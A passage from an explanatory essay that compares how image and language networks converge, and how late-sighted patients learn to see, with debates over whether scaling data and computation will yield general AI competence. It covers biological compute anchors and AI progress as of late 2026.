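### Do separately trained networks converge?

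A linear map might work because image and language networks represent the world in similar ways. Huh and colleagues propose that this similarity exists and grows as networks get larger and learn from more data. They call the shared representation "platonic" after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows cast by the same objects.

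Their argument starts from which things occur together. Many training methods give two items, a and b, vectors whose similarity approaches

log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

plus a constant. If forks appear near knives ten times as often as they would by chance, the similarity approaches log 10. Now suppose that every event produced exactly one picture and one sentence. The ratio would be ten in both collections, and both networks would make forks and knives equally similar. Real sentences leave out most of what a picture shows, so Huh and colleagues accept that the match may only be partial.

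"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measures the match between image and language networks using 1,024 pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, it finds the ten others that the image network treats as most similar, then finds the ten captions that the language network treats as most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the fraction of those ten captions that belong to the ten pictures, so three matches give 0.3. Guessing would give about 0.01. Nobody had trained the networks to agree, so this is a better test of convergence than a map trained on picture-caption pairs.

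Better language models matched image networks more closely, but the similarity score reached only 0.16, which is fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that was a lot or a little.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that chance inflates another common measure, which compares the overall layout of the vectors. Longer vectors look more alike by chance, and reporting only the best-matching pair of layers gives deep networks more chances of a high score. Gröger's team estimated the effect of chance by repeatedly shuffling which caption went with which picture. After they corrected for it, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image networks in overall layout fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. So more capable language models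 tend to place more of the same things close together as image networks do, but there is little evidence that the distances also match.

The most damaging criticism is that the score drops when the collection is much larger. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the neighbour test with up to 15 million pictures and captions, and the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. If a collection of 1,024 contains only two cars, both networks may count them as close neighbours. In a collection of millions, the image network can find cars in the same pose while the language network finds captions that mention the same model of car, so their choices overlap less.

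The test had become harder, but that doesn't explain the whole drop in agreement between image and language networks, because two image networks or two language networks kept much more of their agreement. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours instead of the nearest ten, agreement between image and language networks held steady. So the networks share broad categories but arrange the members of a category differently.

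Language and image networks agree only to a limited extent, partly because captions leave out details like pose. When Koepke's team used longer descriptions, of up to 500 words, the agreement increased, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. They also found that recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests no longer align better with image networks.

The shared structure can still affect what a model does. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares vectors that push a model towards producing particular words. In vision and language models, these vectors mostly line up after a rotation, which is more restrictive than a general linear map because it can't stretch anything. The researchers took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to one region of a picture inside a model that accepts both pictures and text.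 The model then reported a different object in that region. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score. However, an experiment on the names of objects mainly tests the broad categories that Koepke's team agrees are shared.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that even a high similarity score can't establish what a network represents. Two networks could respond similarly to squirrels because both represent squirrels, or because both respond to something that usually appears with squirrels, such as trees.

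### What text teaches about how things look

The text used to train the language model also matters. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then connected each model to the same image encoder, gave it the same training with pictures, and tested it on 16 sets of visual questions. Differences in the scores therefore came from the text.

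A small amount of text describing objects, colours and positions helped, but adding more soon made little difference. Text involving reasoning, such as computer code, mathematics and science, kept helping until it made up about 75% of the text mixture. This benefit was similar with three encoders. Perceptual tasks, such as reading the words in a picture, depended more on the encoder and on later training with pictures.

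Han and colleagues conclude that reasoning learned from text carries over to images. But many visual questions require some reasoning, so a model can improve on them without seeing any better. In the main search for a good mixture, average scores ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7% with a single random seed, so some of the ranking could be luck.

Huh and colleagues also describe evidence that doesn't depend on connecting an encoder. Sharma and colleagues (2024) had language models write programs that draw pictures, and an image network trained only on these drawings learned features that were useful for real photographs. The language models must have picked up a good deal about shapes and layouts from text.

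Han is also the corresponding author of *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), which describes training networks on text and pictures together from the start. Adding text to a fixed amount of picture data steadily improved the networks' answers to visual questions, but adding captioned pictures to a fixed amount of text slightly worsened their language performance. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also reports that text helps with vision while pictures barely affect performance on text. The lack of benefit from pictures counts against Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, which implies that each kind of data should improve learning from the other.

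Another experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* had results much like those of Held's patients. The researchers used computer-generated scenes of simple objects to train a network to draw scenes from descriptions and answer questions about them. In one version, they removed yellow from the questions and captions but left it in the drawing exercises. The network did no better on questions about yellow than one that had never encountered the colour. But after the researchers put yellow back, the network that had drawn it learned to answer those questions much faster than the other network.

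That network had already been trained on the word "yellow" paired with yellow objects, but only in exercises that went from words to pictures. It needed further training to use the connection from pictures to words. So how quickly a learner improves after failing a first test can reveal what the test missed.

The same work found that networks rely too heavily on language if images are introduced late in training, a problem similar to the one Kleinman and colleagues had predicted.

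### How close is this to Molyneux's question?

The comparison with newly sighted people holds for the overall pattern. GPT-J can't use an encoder's output at all without a trained map, and BEIT's vectors are the wrong length for it. Once the map is trained, GPT-J can describe pictures although its own weights haven't changed, so its knowledge of squirrels still comes entirely from text. Two systems can therefore organise things in partly similar ways and still need experience to connect them. Altieri made the same point about inborn knowledge of shape in people.

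The comparison is weaker on how the connection forms. The map learns from captioned pictures, and the captions presumably named many of the animals in the test. Held's patients could also look at things while holding them, but nobody prepared those examples, and the retest used new objects. The patients probably had fewer examples too. Krojer's team trained each connector for 12,000 steps with eight captioned pictures per step, or 96,000 examples. A boy who picked up something new every ten seconds for five days, awake 16 hours a day, would get about 29,000.

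Text also differs greatly from touch as a source of knowledge, because sighted people wrote most of it and often describe how things look. Blind children hear such descriptions in conversation, so a language model's knowledge is closer to what a blind child learns from conversation than to what she learns with her hands. Conversation would have been little help with the building-block shapes in Held's study, which had no familiar names.

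The biggest difference is that the encoders had already been trained on images. CLIP had even been trained to match images with text, so its success is weak evidence about Molyneux's question. BEIT and DINOv2 are fairer tests, but they are more like someone who has seen for years than like Held's patients, who had had two days of poor vision. The untrained encoder isn't a good stand-in for those patients either, because retinal waves and growth had already shaped the visual areas of their brains.

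This difference is an advantage for Held's question about someone who had seen and felt things only on separate occasions, because BEIT and GPT-J had also learned separately until the researchers trained the map.

To answer that question, researchers would have to connect the networks without any paired examples, using only the relations among pictures and the relations among words. Leibniz thought a newly sighted man could do something similar by reasoning about the corners of a cube. Schnaus and colleagues (2025) matched images to words in this way using sets of 100 categories, but Koepke and colleagues, who cite the study, say such results do not extend to the variety of real pictures and text.

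## What follows for forecasts that more data will produce general competence?

Language models learned to describe pictures without a newborn's eyes or brain, and much of the recent progress in AI has come from making such models larger. Many people forecast that further scaling will produce general competence, the ability to do nearly everything a capable person can do. Both supporters and critics of this forecast appeal to how children learn, and we can check some of their arguments against evidence from people who gained sight late.

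### Falling error and broad ability

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two claims that forecasters often treat as one. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a network's error falls predictably as developers use more computation to train it, whether through a larger network, more data or both. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new abilities appear as the error falls.

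For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next word in text it has not seen before. It roughly follows

error = a × C⁻ᵏ

where C is the amount of computation and a and k are constants. Researchers have found values of k between 0.07 and 0.35, depending on the task. If k is 0.1, ten times the computation cuts the error by about a fifth, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times the computation (2¹⁰). If k is 0.35, halving it takes only about seven times as much.

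The weak hypothesis is easy to test, and it had held for many network designs and a wide range of sizes when Rushing and Gomez-Lavin wrote. Engineers rely on it when they try out a design on a small network before paying for a large one. The strong hypothesis matters more, because investors are unlikely to spend billions just to predict words slightly better.

The main argument that more data will produce general competence comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He argued in 2023 that to predict the next word well enough, a model has to understand the reality that produced the text. For instance, knowing what happens to falling glass helps a model continue a sentence about a glass sliding off a table. This is plausible, but a model's prediction error is an average over an enormous amount of text, so it can drop because the model has learned more names and dates, while some rarely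 needed ability is still missing.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that the strong hypothesis doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when, so a supporter can always expect a missing ability in the next model. They also cite evidence that some sudden jumps in ability come from how tests are scored. For example, a test might count a sum as correct only if all ten digits are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time would almost never get the whole answer (0.5¹⁰ is about 0.1%). At 90% per digit it would succeed 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Steady improvement on digits therefore looks like a sudden jump when only whole answers are scored.

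A forecaster can answer the objection by predicting which ability will emerge and when, but few people can do this confidently for vision. *Visual General Intelligence*, an August 2026 white paper, treats it as an open question whether larger visual models will gain unexpected abilities, as language models have.

### The bitter lesson and its early critics

The best-known defence of scaling is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that predates current language models. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research. Programs that relied on human knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision did well at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually beat them. He concluded that researchers should stop building in their own ideas about space and objects, and build only methods that can discover such things.

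This lesson is about computation and covers search as well as learning, so it doesn't imply that reading more text is enough. Sutton seems to want something different. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel summarised Sutton's vision as a system that makes sense of raw sensory data from scratch, as an animal does.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the most prominent early critic, argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning needs too much data and transfers poorly to new situations. He wanted to combine it with other methods. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. Deep networks have since improved far past the point where he expected trouble, but developers have also added reinforcement learning and tools such as proof checkers, so this progress doesn't show that data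 alone was enough.

Sutton's side has done well on the narrower question of what has driven progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that improvement since 2020 has come from computation, and that better methods can be measured by how much computation they save.

### "Late-sighted people learn quickly, so data is enough"

Newly sighted children learned to match what they felt to what they saw within about a week, and to pick out faces within months. If a brain that has never seen can learn this fast, perhaps any reasonable learner could learn the rest from enough examples.

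The problem with this argument is that retinal waves and years of growth, touch and conversation had already prepared the children's brains well. One boy learned to match touch to sight in five days, with perhaps 80 waking hours of seeing. This is impressive evidence of what a prepared learner can do with little data, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how much an unprepared learner could achieve with a large amount of data.

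People often make a similar mistake about driving. Yann LeCun, who helped to invent convolutional networks, often says that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Sutskever puts the figure at ten hours in his November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He adds that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive, even though a small child sees little variety.

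If children are awake for 4,000 hours a year, as Frank and colleagues assume, a five-year-old has been awake for about 20,000 hours. A late-sighted teenager is a better guide to what a few hours of seeing can teach, because she has a teenager's mind but little visual experience. After a year, some late-sighted people still could not tell which of two overlapping shapes was in front. A learner driver's ten hours of practice depend on all the hours of seeing that came before them.

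The evidence does support a more modest forecast, that an already capable system can learn to use a new kind of input with little additional training. The small connectors that let language models describe pictures also support this forecast.

### "They never fully catch up, so data cannot replace missing structure"

Critics of scaling can point to people who had cataracts removed as babies and, after many years of seeing, still had trouble noticing how the features of a face are spaced.

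As far as anyone knows, the people in these studies were born with the usual structure but missed early visual data. Their deficits show that later data can't always make up for that loss. An empiricist could welcome this finding, since it suggests that the first months of looking matter a great deal.

This also probably does not apply to machines. A brain becomes harder to change partly because certain molecules restrict its plasticity, and a person has only one childhood. An engineer can raise a network's learning rate again or train a new network on all the data from the start, though retraining might be very expensive.

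A better parallel is with what happens after training ends. Developers usually stop changing a language model's connections before people use it, so in this respect it is less adaptable than any late-sighted adult. Karpathy told Patel that agents would take about a decade to work properly, partly because you can't tell them something and expect them to remember it. Collecting more text before training would not obviously fix this. Models may instead need a learning rule that works during use.

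Language models can learn temporarily from the text they are given, though, an ability that came from training on text without anyone designing it directly. Karpathy compares what a model retains from training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text it is currently processing to working memory. Patel quantified the difference for Llama 3, a model with 70 billion connections trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its connections store about 0.07 bits for each token of training text, while its working memory uses 320 kilobytes for each token of the current text, about 35 million times as much.

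Scaling has already produced one kind of learning that engineers did not build in. We don't yet know whether it can also produce lasting learning, and we can't find out from studies of sight-restoration patients. Agents have also improved faster than Karpathy expected. About a year after his interview, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### "Newborns come equipped, so systems without that equipment will stall"

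Luo, Li and Deng (2025) give the most developed recent version of this argument in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*. Very young children have what psychologists call core knowledge, a basic grasp of objects, actions, number, space and social relations, and they build harder abilities on it. Language models learn the harder abilities from text and may never learn the simple ones.

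Luo and colleagues think this explains two familiar weaknesses. One is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines. The other is that a small change to a problem can make a model fail, as might happen if its advanced skills were not built on basic ones. They cite tests in which GPT-4o came close to people at understanding others' intentions, which children typically manage at six or seven, but failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which some children manage at three. Larger models did no better than smaller ones at the second task.

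Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) take a similar view. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Josh Tenenbaum says that people start out intelligent at simple things and build from there, while today's AI starts out very dumb and becomes very smart. His colleague Jacob Andreas thinks language models may be built backwards, because they learn from the finished products of human thought and skip what comes before language. An MIT team built a system that reasons explicitly about people's goals, and it passed 98% of tests based on infants' common sense.

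Late-sighted children support the premise that people are born with some innate structure. They see some illusions two days after surgery, long before they could have learned much about perspective. But they also lack abilities that one might have expected to be innate, such as seeing the faces of a drawn cube as one object. The innate structure seems to consist mostly of ways to learn.

A different learner may find another way to the same ability, so it doesn't follow that other systems will stall. For example, networks with no built-in knowledge of objects learned from video that hidden objects still exist, though they showed no reliable sign of learning that solid objects can't pass through each other.

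GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, so its failures are a poor guide to what the best models do now. The finding that size made no difference came from models of the same period, and it would be stronger evidence against scaling if it also held for current models.

Luo and colleagues don't believe that the design of language models prevents them from acquiring core knowledge. They propose generating huge amounts of artificial training data to teach it, so they disagree with supporters of scaling mainly about which data to use.

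### "A child sees more than a language model reads"

LeCun has a different objection. He thinks language models get too little data of the right kind, and he supports this with a calculation. He gave the earlier version to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024, in *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and a newer one to Annelies Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*.

Both versions of LeCun's calculation start with a four-year-old who has been awake for a total of 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. In 2024 he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second. He now counts one byte a second for each of about a million nerve fibres per eye, or two million for both eyes. He has also raised his figure for the text.

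| | 2024 figures | Newer figures |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes a second through the eyes | 20 million | 2 million |
| Bytes seen by age four | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bytes of training text | 2 × 10¹³ | About 10¹⁴ |
| Bytes seen for each byte of text | About 58 | About 1 |

The child's fifty-fold advantage has therefore almost disappeared. The newer figures barely support the headline of The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), although the article itself correctly describes the two amounts as about the same.

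Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while a short sentence can contain something that took years to discover. Fridman raised this objection with LeCun, saying that language is already highly compressed. According to The Next Web, LeCun replied that video is redundant but dense with information about how the world works. That may be true, but then his argument depends on what video contains, and the byte count adds little to it.

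A more serious problem is that people born blind receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they develop full general intelligence. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), a report on a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, notes that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, although seeing what words refer to may speed up learning. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) cites studies in which people born blind understood colour concepts much as sighted people do.

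LeCun's answer, quoted in Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, is that "for blind children, it's touch". But by his own method of counting, touch would give a blind child less data than a language model gets from text. Giulia Corniani and Hannes Saal estimated in 2020 that about 230,000 nerve fibres carry touch signals from the whole skin. At one byte a second each, these fibres would deliver about 1.3 × 10¹³ bytes by the age of four, roughly a ninth of what LeCun counts for sight and an eighth of what he counts for text.

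Vision also can't be the main reason children need so few words. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares a small language model, which needed about 230 billion words to reach a modest level of grammar, with a child, who hears around 100 million by age 13. Frank (2023) puts the lower limit for a 20-year-old at 30 million, and points out that even a child who hears much less language than others can learn the rules of a new board game. Blind children don't need vastly more words than sighted children, as they would if sight made up the difference.

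Children must be getting more from their data, either because their brains are better prepared or because the data are better. The psychologist Alison Gopnik emphasises that children produce much of their own evidence. In an interview with Cowen (2025), *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, she described her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He banged it and turned it over, and hardly tried to eat it. A blind child can experiment in this way too. Gopnik suspects such behaviour is much more systematic than it looks, and would like to test this with recordings from head-mounted cameras.

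The reply from blindness is limited because no blind child has learned from text alone. They all move about, handle things and talk with people who respond. LeCun's broader claim is that intelligence needs some contact with a reality, which could be simulated. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, similarly argue that a system's symbols must be connected to what they stand for but that it doesn't need a body. Blindness is compatible with both claims and counts only against the idea that a mind needs an enormous volume of sensory data.

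Late-sighted people could already reason and talk before surgery, but this did not let them see well afterward. General intelligence can develop without sight, and it doesn't bring good sight with it. An AI system might likewise reason extremely well and still make crude mistakes about what is in a picture.

### "Evolution did the pretraining"

Perhaps children need little data because evolution has already given them most of what they would otherwise have to learn. Karpathy calls pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a language model learns from an enormous collection of text, "crappy evolution". He points to the newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes and clearly hasn't learned to do so by practice. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate what people have written, and he thinks the result is more like a ghost than an animal.

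Patel objected that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. The relative sizes of Llama 3 and the human genome support him. Llama 3's 70 billion connections take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 190 times the genome's capacity, so the genome is too small to hold anything like the contents of the internet.

Karpathy largely agreed, but said that during pretraining a model both picks up facts and develops general ways of solving problems. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep what he calls the cognitive core, because he suspects that models rely too much on their memories.

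Patel's description fits the patients better than the zebra example does. After their eyes were cleared, they still had to learn to recognise faces and to see whole objects in still pictures. If evolution had given people a nearly finished visual system, clearing the eye should have been enough, apart from any damage done by blindness. Evolution evidently contributed a great deal, but much of it became useful only after the right experience.

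Sutskever thinks evolution may well have given us a powerful head start in vision, hearing and movement, because our ancestors needed these for hundreds of millions of years. They never needed to write computer programs, yet people also learn mathematics and coding from few examples, so he concludes that people must have a better way of learning.

This is a good argument, but new skills can draw on old ones. Number and space are both on Luo and colleagues' list of core knowledge, and a child who learns geometry has years of practice with real shapes. The brain areas behind such abilities can also be flexible. In people born blind, cortical areas that usually respond to the sight of faces can respond to their feel. People could be quick at mathematics because they have a general learning method or because they reuse older abilities, and it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

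If Sutskever is right that people learn better because of some principle engineers haven't yet found, adding data to current designs is an inefficient substitute for it. If evolution used a vast amount of computation to find that principle, forecasters also have to consider how much it would take to find it again.

### How much computation would it take?

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when AI would transform the world by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system. She used six biological comparisons, or anchors. Epoch AI describes the two whose estimates differ most. The lifetime anchor is only the computation one human brain performs as a person grows up, while the evolution anchor is all the computation nervous systems have performed since the first nerve cells.

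For the lifetime anchor, at Cotra's central estimate of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in about 30 years, or a billion seconds. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any one time and that each computed about as much as a small worm. The resulting median was about 10⁴¹ operations, according to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. The evolution anchor is about 10¹⁷ times larger than the lifetime anchor.

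Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which already exceeded the lifetime figure. Llama 3, with 70 billion connections and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 6 × 10²⁴ by the standard rule of six operations per connection per token. Leading developers now rarely publish enough to repeat this calculation for their largest models. But even a training run 1,000 times the size of PaLM's would fall short of the evolution anchor by a factor of 40 trillion.

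If the computation used in training runs quadrupled every year, it would reach the evolution anchor about 28 years after PaLM, around 2050. Someone who trusted the lifetime anchor would have expected success by 2022, nearly three decades earlier than someone who trusted the evolution anchor, even though both accept the same facts about computers.

PaLM was not generally competent, so a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough to make every design competent. One reason, suggested by studies of people who gained sight late, is that even a child who has never seen a pattern starts with a great deal of structure, and the lifetime anchor leaves out the computation needed to find it.

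The evolution anchor probably overstates the computation required. Evolution changes genes at random and keeps whatever survives, while training adjusts every connection in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers can also copy ideas from brains, or train on human writing, which contains much of what evolution and culture produced. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists a proposal to cut the anchor's weight in the forecast from 10% to 3% because evolution searches inefficiently.

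The same list includes reasons for a higher estimate. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment, and estimates that include the environment range from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁶⁰ operations. Evolution may also have been lucky on Earth, since only a planet where it succeeded would have anyone to ask the question. Allowing for luck could multiply the computation required by up to a million. Because these estimates are so far apart, the evolution anchor is useful mainly for showing how uncertain the whole calculation is.

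Cotra put most weight on anchors between these extremes. Astral Codex Ten also describes a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, who added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. None of the biological comparisons includes this, because children don't redesign their own brains.

### What AI can do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann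 Hypothesis* (November 2026).

In 2024 LeCun told Fridman that language models can't really reason and certainly can't plan. That claim no longer holds in general. He now makes an exception for mathematics and coding, where he says manipulating symbols is the substance of reasoning, so the proof doesn't contradict his current view. But it does count against anyone who expected systems without the innate structure a newborn has to stall before they reached the hardest mathematics.

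Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is weaker evidence that more data is enough. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, something grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Mathematics suits this method well because a computer can check a proof, as LeCun and Manyika point out in *Learning Abstractions* (2026). The model produces its own examples, so the supply doesn't depend on how much people have written. Sutskever said in 2025, based on online posts, that companies were already using more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Alpöge also guided the approach to the proof until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

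Sutskever worries that reinforcement learning produces narrow skill. He compares current models to a student who practises for 10,000 hours to win programming contests but may have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. In the same interview, he doubted that 100 times the scale would transform everything. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but "something important" will still be missing.

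The critics have more support in vision and robotics. The white paper questioning whether scaling will work for visual models is only a few months old. Even the video network with the most training did no better than chance at spotting impossible events in realistic scenes. At a 2026 conference in Paris, LeCun pointed out that no car could yet drive itself everywhere and no robot could do what a ten-year-old does around the house, The Next Web reports.

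A shortage of recorded hours can't be the whole explanation. Gamble mentions a company, Generalist, that trains robots on about 500,000 hours of people handling things, recorded by devices they wear. That is about 31 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The recordings may lack something a child gets, such as the chance to try things and see what happens, or the networks may learn poorly from them. Earlier experiments on children's video suggest that the networks are at least part of the problem, since a new design learned much more from nearly the same recordings.

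Some forecasters expect very broad competence soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All the update's authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and greatly slow its development. These forecasts name abilities and dates, so they can turn out to be wrong.

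LeCun is far less optimistic. In April 2026 he said that, at the very best, we might be convinced within five years that we are on a good path to human-level intelligence (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He called the expectation that language models will reach that level "complete BS", and believes AI still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs.

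The AI Futures Project could accept much of this and still keep its dates, because its forecast doesn't rest on data alone. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If AI becomes good enough at research, it could help find the missing breakthroughs, including better designs for seeing and acting. Mathematics and coding, the two subjects in which LeCun agrees that language models do well, are useful for this work.

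The studies of late-sighted people give us reason to doubt that more data would be enough to make a learner with the wrong structure generally competent. They can't show whether automated researchers will find a better structure, or how quickly.
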